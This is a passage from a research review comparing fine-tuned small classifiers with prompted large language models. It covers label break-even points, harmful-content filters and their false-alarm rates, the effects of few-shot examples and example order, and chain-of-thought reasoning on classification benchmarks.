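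$$\bar F_s(n) - \sigma_s(n) > \bar F_p + \sigma_p$$

This is a rule of thumb, not a significance test, but it protects a researcher who can train a model only once or twice. The table gives both numbers for the best model of each kind.

| Task | Classes | Zero-shot: average | Zero-shot: cautious | Few-shot: average | Few-shot: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 2 | 350 | 900 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
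| Same meaning? (MRPC) | 2 | 350 | 500 | 375 | 700 |
| Grammatical? (CoLA) | 2 | 350 | 700 | 500 | never |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 2 | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 | never |
| News topic (AG News) | 4 | 40 | 60 | 300 | 800 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 6 | 30 | 50 | 250 | 600 |
| User's intent (SNIPS) | 7 | 30 | 40 | 50 | never |
| Encyclopedia topic (DBPedia) | 14 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

To match the best zero-shot model, small models need 30 to 40 labelled samples on the tasks with four or more classes, and 350 or more on those with two. The paper's title gives the break-even point as 100 samples, which is an average and a poor estimate for any of these tasks.

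In Hilbig's benchmark, prompted small models fell furthest behind on tasks with many classes. Training becomes worthwhile soonest on such tasks here, so it is a natural remedy. But the number of classes may not be the reason training helps sooner on them. Three of the two-class tasks depend on grammar or on comparing two texts, which is hard for a small encoder, and the prompted models already do well on sentiment, which leaves little room for improvement.

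Allowing for variance raises the number of labels the small model needs to outperform prompting by 100 to 200% on average across Pecher and colleagues' comparisons. The increase is smaller against zero-shot prompting, ranging from 0% on DBPedia to 157% on sentiment. It is larger against few-shot prompting, which also uses labels, because few-shot scores vary more from run to run. On SNIPS, the small model's average score moves ahead at 50 labels, but the lead is never large enough to remain after allowing for variance, even with all 15,000 labels. The small model's scores vary most when it has few labels, and the variance almost disappears once training uses more than about 60% of the data.

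Somewhat larger models need fewer labels. Pecher and colleagues also trained Flan-T5, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B to follow instructions for each task. With 10 labelled texts, these models came close to the scores they reached with the full training set. BERT and RoBERTa needed between 40 and 20,000 labels to outperform them.

All these numbers depend on how well the prompted models performed. Pecher and colleagues tuned one prompt on Mistral 7B and used it for every model. GPT-4o-mini was also never a frontier model. A stronger model with its own prompt would probably raise the break-even points, and on some tasks the small model might never match it.

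### Tests against newer commercial models

Several studies have compared trained small models with commercial models from 2025 and 2026, but none measured a break-even point. The most striking results come from *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026), which covers relation classification. In this task, the model reads a sentence with two marked names and chooses the relation between them, such as birthplace or employer. Christou and Tsoumakas used LoRA to train five models of 0.36 to 3 billion parameters on up to 200,000 examples per run.

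On seven collections of news, web and encyclopedia text, Llama 3.2 3B averaged an F1 of 0.844 and Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 0.828. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.693 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.662, both with no examples in their prompts. The small models had two solved examples in each prompt, but a version of Llama trained and tested without them still reached 0.821. A fine-tuned RoBERTa also beat both commercial models.

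The set-up explains part of this lead. The commercial models got a list of permitted labels, some with names like "org:top_members/employees", and any answer that didn't match a label exactly counted as wrong. GPT-5.4 also ran at its default setting, without reasoning. The comparison is therefore between training on a large dataset and prompting with a bare list of labels. A careful prompt with definitions might have narrowed the gap.

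The lead looks even larger on fiction and biography, where the best small model scores 0.833 and GPT-5.4 scores 0.578. However, GPT-4o wrote the labels for one of the two collections, so the small models were partly learning to imitate it. On the other collection, which has human labels, the best small model scores 0.92 and GPT-5.4 scores 0.83.

Christou and Tsoumakas trained each of their 30 configurations once, and two of them failed. One version of Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.277 because it often answered with labels from the wrong collection. One version of SmolLM3-3B scored zero because it wrote out reasoning instead of a label. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* excludes collapsed training runs from its averages, so its averages apply only if a researcher would notice a failure and train again.

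On other tasks, the results range from an equally large lead to a narrow loss:

| Task | Best trained model | Best commercial model | Lead of the trained model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations, seven collections | Llama 3.2 3B, 0.844 | GPT-5.4, 0.693 | 15.1 |
| Security documents | Beam, 95.0% | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, 79.9% | 15.1 |
| Patents, first collection | Llama 3.2 3B, 0.860 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.823 | 3.7 |
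| Patents, second collection | Llama 3.2 3B, 0.785 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.752 | 3.3 |
| Anxiety in Reddit posts | MentalBERT, 0.831 | Claude Sonnet 5, 0.846 | −1.5 |

The security result comes from *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026). With 1,000 test texts, chance can't explain a 15-point lead, but the study's author also built the benchmark. The commercial models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were already out of date when the paper appeared in May 2026, the same month Hilbig ran gpt-5.5.

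The patent results are closer to a fair comparison, because Yousefiramandi and Cooney tested each commercial model without examples, with five examples and with reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with five examples but still scored lower than the trained Llama model. The test sets have only 400 and 533 patents, so chance could explain much of either gap.

Claude Sonnet 5's win comes from Huynh and Pham (2026). *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* used Reddit posts from four mental health forums, with the forum as the label. MentalBERT, an encoder with 0.11 billion parameters, was trained on almost 30,000 posts, while Sonnet 5 was given no examples. On macro F1 over all four labels, Sonnet 5 and ordinary BERT were practically level, at 0.765 and 0.763. Anthropic's strongest models might have done better still, since it was already selling Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, which Ibrahim and Zaki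 tested in the same month.

Two further results are easy to misread. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) classifies political violence by type and reports 72.9% accuracy for its weakest trained model and 65.9% for the best commercial one. That commercial model was Gemini Flash, so the result doesn't show that trained models beat frontier models. On UKP, Pietroń and colleagues report an F1 of 77.3 for GPT-5.2 and 57.7 for a trained BERT. The BERT score comes from much older work, and a newer encoder might do better.

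### A baseline that takes minutes

Researchers had good text classifiers long before language models. A linear classifier counts the words in a text, gives each word a weight for every label and adds up the weights. It ignores word order, but it trains quickly on an ordinary processor.

Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, compared twelve trained methods on 22 collections of topics and reviews. Averaged over all of them, macro F1 is 74.8 for a linear support vector machine (SVM), 82.8 for RoBERTa and 86.1 for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. (The paper's summary gives smaller average gains for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, 7.1% over traditional methods and 1.9% over encoders, than its results by collection imply.)

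The averages don't show how much results differ between tasks. On 20 Newsgroups, which sorts messages into 20 topics, the SVM scores 89.8, ahead of RoBERTa's 86.8 and just behind Llama's 90.4. On a film review task with five grades of sentiment, the SVM scores 34.8 against Llama's 58.7. Single words often indicate a topic, but fine differences in opinion depend more on how the words are combined.

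Training and testing together took 590 times as long for the five largest models as for the traditional methods, and 8.5 times as long as for the encoders. On AG News, the SVM took under 3 minutes per run and scored 91.8, RoBERTa took 2 hours 21 minutes and scored 94.2, and Llama took 14 hours and scored 95.7.

A comparison should include a simple baseline. In Cunha and colleagues' benchmark, a naive Bayes classifier matched the language models on the biomedical articles. On Huynh and Pham's anxiety posts, an SVM scored 0.781, only 6.5 points behind Sonnet 5. Cunha and colleagues didn't test prompted or commercial models, so their benchmark can't show when a frontier model is worth paying for.

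### Filters for harmful content

Companies that run chatbots have to check so many messages that small trained filters are attractive. Two filters from 2026 show how much such models have improved, though readers can learn little about frontier models from the published comparisons.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder from Fastino Labs. The encoder takes the label names as part of its input and scores all the labels in one pass. The paper compares it with six open-weight filters with 7 to 27 billion parameters. GLiGuard averages an F1 of 87.7 on users' requests, against 89.4 for the best baseline, PolyGuard-Qwen 7B. On chatbot responses it averages 82.7, against 84.1 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. It handles up to 16 times as many texts per second as that model.

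Zaratiana and colleagues picked the rule for combining GLiGuard's outputs because it gave the best average on these same benchmarks. That choice added 0.7 points on requests, so the true gap to the best filter is probably slightly wider. GLiGuard also has a weakness on XSTest that is not visible in the averages. XSTest includes harmless texts that resemble harmful ones, and GLiGuard scores 74.3 on it, compared with 94.7 for WildGuard 7B.

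*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud et al., 2026) describes a larger filter, which the company Reflection released in November. It has 28.7 billion parameters but uses only 3.2 billion per token, and it scores each message from 0 to 1 for each of 14 kinds of harm. On Reflection's own benchmark, Iris has a higher F1 than the four open-weight filters and three general open-weight models it was compared with, at 88.8 on requests and 89.0 on responses. Iris had learned Reflection's policy in training, while most of the others were given it in the prompt.

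Both papers show that small trained filters can match or beat larger open-weight models. Neither includes a closed commercial model as a baseline, so they don't show how the filters compare with frontier models.

### Equal F1, unequal false alarms

F1 is a poor guide to how a filter will perform in use. A filter flags messages that score above a threshold, and lowering that threshold catches more harmful messages but causes more false alarms. F1 measures performance at one threshold on one test set, where harmful messages are usually far more common than in real traffic.

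Let $\pi$ be the share of messages that are harmful, $R$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages that the filter flags. Then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful and two filters each catch 90 of them. One has a false-positive rate of 1% and flags 99 harmless messages, so its precision is 90/189, or about 48%. The other has a false-positive rate of 3% and flags 297 harmless messages, three times as many, so its precision is 90/387, or about 23%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, their F1 scores would be 94.2 and 93.3, a difference of only about one point.

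The results for Iris show the same problem with real filters. Besides F1, Ovalle and colleagues measured how many harmful requests each model catches when it is allowed to flag at most 5% or 10% of safe requests.

| Model | Parameters | F1 | Safe requests flagged at usual threshold | Harm caught, 5% limit | Harm caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 28.7 billion | 88.8 | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
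| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 88.5 | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 86.1 | 7.7% | 66.1% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 21 billion | 76.5 | 4.8% | 66.1% | 74.9% |

Iris and DeepSeek score almost the same on F1 and at the 10% limit, but at the 5% limit Iris's catch rate is 32 points higher. The OpenAI filter scores 12 points lower than DeepSeek on F1 but almost 20 points higher at the 5% limit.

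DeepSeek drops sharply because it reasons before it answers and then gives nearly every verdict a probability close to 0 or 1. Many of its correct and mistaken flags have almost the same score, so a stricter threshold removes both. With less reasoning effort, it catches 55.1% at the same limit. The two models are about equally accurate for a team that can tolerate 10% false alarms, but Iris is clearly better at a 5% limit.

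Even Iris would produce mostly false alarms in ordinary traffic if these rates held. If 1% of requests were harmful, its precision would be about 7% at the usual threshold and 14% at the 5% limit. Reflection's benchmark deliberately includes borderline requests, so false alarms may be rarer in practice. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to set the threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

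### The cost of labels

Mathur and colleagues estimated that the labels for Walmart's survey comments cost about $11,000. Labelling 10,000 comments with GPT-3.5 cost $16, so $11,000 would have paid for labelling almost 7 million. Fine-tuning would therefore save money only on a very large volume of texts, though the 17 extra points of F1 could also justify the expense.

That estimate is for a large training set. At the same price per label, 500 labels would cost roughly $260, and that many would be enough for several of Pecher and colleagues' tasks. The held-out set and the test set need labels too, though measuring a prompted model's performance also requires a labeled test set.

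Combining the models can also save money. Mathur and colleagues used RoBERTa's labels for comments it classified with high confidence and sent the rest to GPT-3.5. This raised F1 from 96 to 97.5 and cost 4.4% as much to run as sending every comment to GPT-3.5.

Language models can also label the training data. Reflection used a jury of them to label about 60,000 records for Iris, and the jury agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. This is much cheaper than human labelling, but the filter learns some of the jury's mistakes.

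### When the texts or the policy change

A trained model can rely on clues that are common in its training texts and missing elsewhere. In Huynh and Pham's data, 69% of the posts from the anxiety forum contain "anxiety" or a related word. To see how much the models depended on such words, Huynh and Pham deleted the names of all four conditions from the test posts and reran most of the models.

| Model | F1 on anxiety, full text | F1 without the names | Loss in points |
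|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 0.812 | 0.559 | 25.4 |
| Linear SVM, trained | 0.781 | 0.632 | 14.9 |
| BERT, trained | 0.824 | 0.694 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, zero-shot | 0.806 | 0.720 | 8.6 |

The trained Qwen model is slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna on the full posts, but 16 points behind when the names of conditions are removed. That matters for an early-warning system, which is most useful for people who haven't yet named their condition. Some loss is unavoidable because the deleted words are evidence. Training alone doesn't explain Qwen's large drop, since BERT was trained on the same forums and lost only half as much. Huynh and Pham didn't repeat the test with Claude Sonnet 5.

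A change of policy can hurt accuracy even if the texts stay the same. On four public benchmarks of harmful requests, Iris averages an F1 of 0.816. When Ovalle and colleagues removed the 16% of requests whose labels two other language models judged to conflict with Reflection's policy, the average rose to 0.941. Part of that rise may come from removing borderline requests that are hard to classify under any policy. DeepSeek scores 0.940 on the remaining requests, so Iris doesn't keep the lead in F1 that it has over general models on Reflection's own benchmark.

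Iris's input doesn't include a written policy, so a team that wants to add a fifteenth kind of harm has to collect examples of it and retrain the filter. A team using a prompted model can add a paragraph to the instructions instead. Both teams then need newly labelled test messages to find out whether the change worked.

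## What examples in the prompt do

A team can put a few labelled texts in the prompt instead of training a model on them. These examples can change the model's answers in several ways.

Suppose a company sorts customer messages into Billing, Technical and Other, and its prompt includes the message "I was charged twice" with the label "Billing". This example shows that Billing is a permitted label and that the answer should be a single word. If five of six examples are about billing, the model may also infer that most messages are. An example such as "The app crashes when I try to pay", labelled "Technical", shows where the boundary between Technical and Billing lies. Instructions can easily cover the labels and the format, but boundaries are harder to put into words, so examples could be most useful for showing them.

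### Random labels and wrong labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much correct labels in a prompt's examples matter in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave 16 examples to six language models, the largest of which was GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Replacing the correct labels with random ones from the list of permitted labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 points on average in classification tasks.

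Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format.

Random labels are a mild test when there are only two possible labels, because about half will be right by chance. GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10 points when every example had the wrong label, but it was still higher than with no examples.

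Later work found that models can learn a lot from the labels if the pattern is consistent. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao (2026) gave three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters examples with arbitrary labels, so the models had to learn from the examples which label went with which kind of sentence. Gao found that at each label in the prompt, some of the model's attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, store the class of the sentence before it. Other heads then look up the label that fits the new sentence.

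Consistently wrong labels in the examples can outweigh correct written definitions. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) classified reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. For each report, the prompt included the codebook and the 20 most similar reports from a set of about 21,000 labelled ones. Mistral 7B reached a weighted F1 (an average that counts common classes more) of 0.774. When they reassigned the examples' labels but kept the codebook's correct definitions, its score fell to 0.455. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.806 to 0.430.

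Mishra and colleagues also found that good examples can narrow the gap between a small and a large model. Mistral 7B trailed Llama 3.3 70B by 15.6 points on these reports with the codebook alone, but by only 3.2 when similar examples were added. Random examples lowered F1 in all 12 comparisons.

Most of Mistral's gain came from the labels of the retrieved texts. Giving each report the most common label among its 20 neighbours, without using a language model, achieved 93% of the gain on the test set. On sentences from party platforms, which have 49 possible labels, the same method achieved 75% of the gain. A team with thousands of labelled texts to search could also use them to fine-tune a small model, so its situation differs from that of a team writing six examples by hand.

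### Missing labels and the order of examples

Models can also fail to predict a label that none of the examples have. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. One task was to decide whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", every model got 12% or less of the dog descriptions right, compared with 51 to 86% when the examples were balanced. Qwen3-8B got 42% right with seven "cat" examples and one "dog" example, but 0% with eight "cat" examples.

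Liu then used nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex" as labels. The models gave these words 42 to 67% of the probability and the correct answer less than 0.2%. Liu attributes this to the models treating the labels in the examples as the full list of permitted answers. The effect is probably weaker in ordinary use, where the prompt lists all the labels and the model can follow instructions. For an instruction-following version of Llama 3.2 3B with its usual chat format, the difference between one-sided and balanced examples was 18 points.

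The label on a single example can affect the results. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested whether models could decide if one sentence follows from another. Most did best when the one example had the label for "follows", but the choice of label made no significant difference to Mistral's results.

The order of the examples also affects the answers, even though it carries no information about the task. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* that reordering the same examples could take a model from close to the best known results to random guessing. An order that worked well for one model didn't necessarily work well for another.

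The effect appears smaller in newer models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried ten sets of examples in ten orders each on 14 open-weight models and GPT-5 Nano, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. On AG News, with eight examples, the standard deviation of accuracy was 2.7 points across orders and 2.8 points across sets. Two random orders of the same examples would differ by about 3 points on average, which is more than Claude Sonnet 4.6's 2-point lead over Gemma 4 31B in Hilbig's benchmark. GPT-5 Nano, the one commercial model tested, was more sensitive to order than 11 of the 14 open-weight models.

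### Examples in a query router

Examples in a prompt can fix one kind of error and cause another. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, July 2026) shows this in a test of 22 open-weight models as routers, which send a user's query to a legal, financial or healthcare system or reject it as unsafe or off-topic. The overall score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on valid queries and accuracy on queries the router should reject, so a router that rejects everything scores zero.

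Granite 4 Tiny, a 7-billion-parameter model from IBM, rejected too many queries when given an ordinary prompt. Its rejection accuracy was 99.75%, but it handled only 37.29% of valid queries correctly. Šléher and colleagues then used DSPy, a program that builds and tests prompts, to reword the prompt and add up to six solved examples. Accuracy on valid queries rose to 94.88%, but rejection accuracy fell to 67.18%.

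They also tested the reworded prompt without examples. The table gives the overall scores for the seven models they tried with all three prompts.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Reworded, no examples | Reworded, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 94.55 | 93.56 | 95.74 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 93.81 | 89.70 | 94.19 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 92.97 | 92.51 | 92.51 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90.58 | 80.64 | 70.43 |
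| Mistral 7B | 81.79 | 77.99 | 90.87 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 60.35 | 20.17 | 67.79 |
| Granite 4 Tiny | 54.29 | 83.05 | 78.66 |

The reworded prompt raised Granite's accuracy on valid queries to 90.90% without any examples, although Šléher and colleagues attribute its recovery on these queries to examples that showed it the right format. Adding examples raised that accuracy by another 4 points but lowered rejection accuracy by 9 points, so Granite's overall score was better without them. On valid queries, the examples helped Mistral 7B much more, raising its accuracy from 67.18% with the reworded prompt alone to 87.93%.

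Granite's changes look at least partly like a shift in how readily it rejects queries. Its original rejection accuracy of 99.75% was not good evidence that it could recognise unsuitable queries, because it also rejected most of the suitable ones. Šléher and colleagues don't state how they scored unusable outputs. If they counted them as rejections, some of that 99.75% came from answers in the wrong format.

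Examples made Qwen3.5 2B much worse. It handled more valid queries correctly but rejected only 56.40% of the queries it should have rejected. DSPy had chosen the examples using just 30 queries, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. For Qwen3.5 4B, the results are identical in every category with and without examples, probably because DSPy's search kept the version without examples.

Qwen3.5 9B had the best score with examples, 95.74. The best score of any larger model was Gemma 3 27B's 96.01, only 0.27 points higher. Every result comes from a single run, so a gap this small doesn't show which model is better. The comparison also favours Qwen, because Gemma had only the ordinary prompt. Both are small models, and the study included no frontier model.

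### From zero to eight examples

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, also from July 2026, Dwivedi and Soni gave five models the same 200 AG News items and varied the number of examples in the prompt from zero to eight. The table gives the macro F1 scores after they corrected an error in the program that read Llama 3.3 70B's answers.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
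| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

The large changes are too big to be due to the choice of 200 items. Llama 3.1 8B's gain with two examples and Llama 3.3 70B's losses with two, five and eight all have p-values below 0.0001. Dwivedi and Soni report no test for Llama 3.1 8B's drop with eight examples, but its 95% interval with eight (0.489 to 0.616) is far below its interval with two (0.819 to 0.910). Llama 4 Scout's drop with one example is similarly clear.

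The gains of the two commercial models could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini improved by 5.2 points with eight examples ($p = 0.12$) and Gemini by 3.6 points with two ($p = 0.23$). Dwivedi and Soni also chose eight and two because they gave the best scores, so the true gains are probably smaller.

One figure in the paper is almost certainly wrong. Dwivedi and Soni report an effect size, Cohen's $d$, of 10.98 for Llama 3.1 8B's improvement from zero to two examples. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. They explain the huge value by saying that the model's results had almost no variance without examples. But a model that gets about half its items right has nearly the highest variance possible for right-or-wrong results, since $0.525 \times 0.475 \approx 0.249$ and the maximum is 0.25. Treating F1 as roughly the share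 of correct answers gives:

$$d \approx \frac{0.866 - 0.525}{\sqrt{(0.249 + 0.116)/2}} \approx 0.80$$

This is still a large effect, but the published value is about 14 times larger. The published effect sizes for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini are also about 14 times too large. Since $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$, Dwivedi and Soni probably divided by the standard error of the average, which shrinks as the test set grows, instead of the standard deviation.

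Dwivedi and Soni's explanation of the collapse at eight examples is also doubtful. They suggest that the longer prompt overwhelmed Llama 3.1 8B, but the model accepts 128,000 tokens, and eight short news stories fill less than 1% of that. A more likely cause is the particular examples or their order. They used one fixed set for each number of examples and always grouped the examples by label, so their results can't separate the effect of having eight examples from the effect of having those eight in that order.

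### Too many examples

*The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with up to 160 examples. The task was to classify software requirements, for example as functional (what a program should do) or non-functional (such as how fast or secure it should be). For each requirement, the prompt included labelled examples that shared its distinctive words.

On PURE, the larger of their two collections, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly got worse. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, and Mistral 7B kept improving. Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start. Llama 3.1 8B benefited from 5 to 20 examples here, which is further evidence that the number of examples alone didn't cause its collapse on AG News.

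Small models had more trouble on a task with 12 labels. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B declined sharply as Tang and colleagues added examples. The two GPT models didn't drop much, and DeepSeek-V3 was still improving between 120 and 160 examples. Llama 3.2 3B tended to give several labels to one requirement, so too many examples can also damage the output format that a few examples are supposed to teach.

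Prompt length may not be the only reason for the decline. The closest matches go in first, so later examples are less relevant and dilute the good ones.

With the number of examples that worked best for each model, Llama 3.1 8B matched the much larger DeepSeek-V3 at separating functional from non-functional requirements, both scoring a weighted F1 of 0.95 against 0.93 for GPT-4o. Tang and colleagues chose the number of examples on the same collection that they used for the final comparison, so the scores are probably slightly too high. Still, giving every model 100 examples would have produced very different results for the small ones.

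### Shared prompts in comparisons

Comparing two models on a single shared prompt can show a large gap or a match, depending on the prompt. In Dwivedi and Soni's data, GPT-4o-mini leads Llama 3.1 8B by 32 points with no examples and by 34 points with eight. With one example, Llama leads by 4 points, which could be chance on 200 items.

Examples can put a frontier model at a disadvantage too. In July 2026, *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and two Claude models on LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. In one task, the model must decide whether a contract clause contains a promise not to sue, and the standard prompt includes a few solved examples. With the examples, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" for 98.7% of the 154 clauses and got 83 right (53.9%), about what it would have scored by answering "yes" every time. Without them, it answered "yes" for 45.5% of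 the clauses and got 143 right (92.9%).

A small model with 80% accuracy would have beaten GPT-5.4 by 26 points in the first comparison and lost by 13 in the second. The examples weren't misleading for every model, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.1% and 96.8% with them.

GPT-5.4 also did badly with examples on four other LegalBench tasks, scoring between 36.4% and 66.9% accuracy, but Simpson and colleagues reran only the one task without examples. They developed a rival system that looks better when GPT-5.4 scores poorly. To their credit, they ran the extra test and warn readers that the low scores don't measure what GPT-5.4 can do.

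A fairer comparison gives each model the prompt that suits it best and allows the same number of attempts to find it. Those attempts have to be judged on labelled texts outside the test set. Choosing the order of the examples, at least, doesn't require many such texts. Li and colleagues found that trying 16 to 32 orders recovered over 98% of the accuracy of the best order on classification tasks, and that about 250 labelled texts were enough to choose well.

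Researchers also need to know why a score improved. One labelled news story can't teach a model to tell four kinds of news apart, so Llama 3.1 8B must have known most of what it needed before it saw an example. Its score of 0.525 without examples was a poor measure of its ability to classify news, though it did show that the prompt worked badly. The 20 similar reports that Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral 7B did more than fix the format of its answers, because their labels showed how human coders had treated similar cases. Running the same prompt without examples but with clearer instructions, as Šléher and colleagues did, helps to separate the gains from fixing the format from the gains from new information in the labels.

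## What step-by-step reasoning adds

With chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it chooses a label. Unlike solved examples, this method needs no labelled texts. The effect on small models varies widely. In a benchmark from March 2026, the same instruction brought one 8-billion-parameter model 8 points closer to GPT-5.2 and left another almost 6 points further behind.

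### How written reasoning changes a label

A model that answers directly picks the most probable label $y$ for the text $x$. A model that reasons first writes a series of steps $z_1, \dots, z_m$, each of which depends on the text and the steps before it. The label then depends on both the text and the whole chain $z$:

$$z_i \sim p(z_i \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, z)$$

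A model that reasons step by step can use what it has written when it chooses the label, though the reasoning adds no outside evidence. Proboszcz and Cichosz suggest having the model first list the phrases relevant to the decision.

Step-by-step reasoning can bring out an indirect meaning. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a model labelled the tweet "Dry your eyes mate, they're only trousers" as not ironic when it answered directly and as ironic after reasoning. Reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. The reference label for the question "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" is "human", which the model chose when it answered directly, but after reasoning it chose "description".

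In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tracked such changes by cutting off a model's reasoning after each token and reading the probability of each label at that point. For one harmless request, the probability of "unsafe" started at 9% and reached 99% by the end of the chain. The average probability across many false alarms rose in the same way. Some rise was inevitable because they had selected cases that ended in the wrong label, but the models also ended up giving that label a probability close to 100%.

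### Voting over several chains

A model usually samples its tokens at random, so a second chain for the same text can end in a different label. Self-consistency samples $K$ chains and takes the most common label:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[y^{(k)} = y]$$

Here $y^{(k)}$ is the label at the end of chain $k$. Pietroń and colleagues took a vote over the answers from four different prompts, whereas self-consistency keeps one prompt and varies only the sampled reasoning.

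Taking a majority vote over several reasoning chains corrects occasional slips but makes a consistent misreading more likely to determine the final label. With two labels and five independent chains, the majority is correct 84% of the time if each chain has a 70% chance of reaching the correct label, but only 32% of the time if that chance is 40%.

### Prompted and trained reasoning

Ordinary models write out their reasoning when prompted to. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, learn to do this in training, often through reinforcement learning that rewards reasoning that leads to good answers. Developers also train smaller models to imitate a reasoning model's written reasoning, a process called distillation.

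Some models, including Qwen3, have a switch that turns trained reasoning on or off. Running the same model both ways is the cleanest test of what reasoning adds, because the parameters stay the same. Comparing a distilled model with the model it came from also measures everything else the extra training changed.

### Seven strategies on five tasks

Guo and colleagues' TextReasoningBench tests prompted reasoning on news topics (AG News), question types (TREC), film reviews (SST-2), irony in tweets (SemEval-2018) and sarcasm (iSarcasmEval). Its nine models range from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.2. The prompts contain no solved examples, except in a short follow-up experiment.

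Besides direct answers, chain of thought and self-consistency, the benchmark includes four other strategies:

- Tree of thoughts branches into several partial chains and follows the most promising ones.
- Graph of thoughts also lets branches merge.
- Bagging of cues collects separate short observations and combines the labels they point to.
- Long chain of thought allows 2,048 tokens of output instead of 512. Guo and colleagues report it for only six of the models.

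The table shows macro F1, in points, with direct answers and then with chain of thought.

| Model | News | Questions | Reviews | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 74.3 → 77.9 | 67.4 → 61.5 | 91.0 → 91.1 | 40.4 → 60.1 | 28.6 → 47.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 → 81.5 | 82.9 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.9 | 70.2 → 62.0 | 62.1 → 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3 → 83.9 | 81.8 → 76.0 | 92.9 → 90.6 | 44.0 → 66.1 | 32.0 → 53.0 |
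| GPT-4o-mini | 82.8 → 86.7 | 85.4 → 84.0 | 92.8 → 93.3 | 66.7 → 65.9 | 51.7 → 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3 → 84.7 | 85.8 → 86.1 | 94.4 → 94.3 | 79.3 → 74.8 | 67.0 → 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.5 → 84.4 | 83.6 → 86.9 | 94.0 → 94.1 | 71.5 → 76.4 | 53.7 → 60.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 84.8 → 86.9 | 88.2 → 88.7 | 94.7 → 93.7 | 71.6 → 70.8 | 56.4 → 57.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 87.9 → 88.6 | 88.4 → 89.5 | 94.8 → 94.6 | 79.0 → 77.1 | 61.9 → 62.5 |
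| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 → 86.7 | 92.6 → 92.3 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 85.9 → 86.0 | 75.0 → 75.3 |

Chain of thought raises the score in 26 of the 45 comparisons and lowers it in 19. GPT-5.2's scores barely change, and its drop on news amounts to about six stories in 500. The largest gains are on irony and sarcasm, for Gemma and Qwen3-8B, whose direct answers were very poor.

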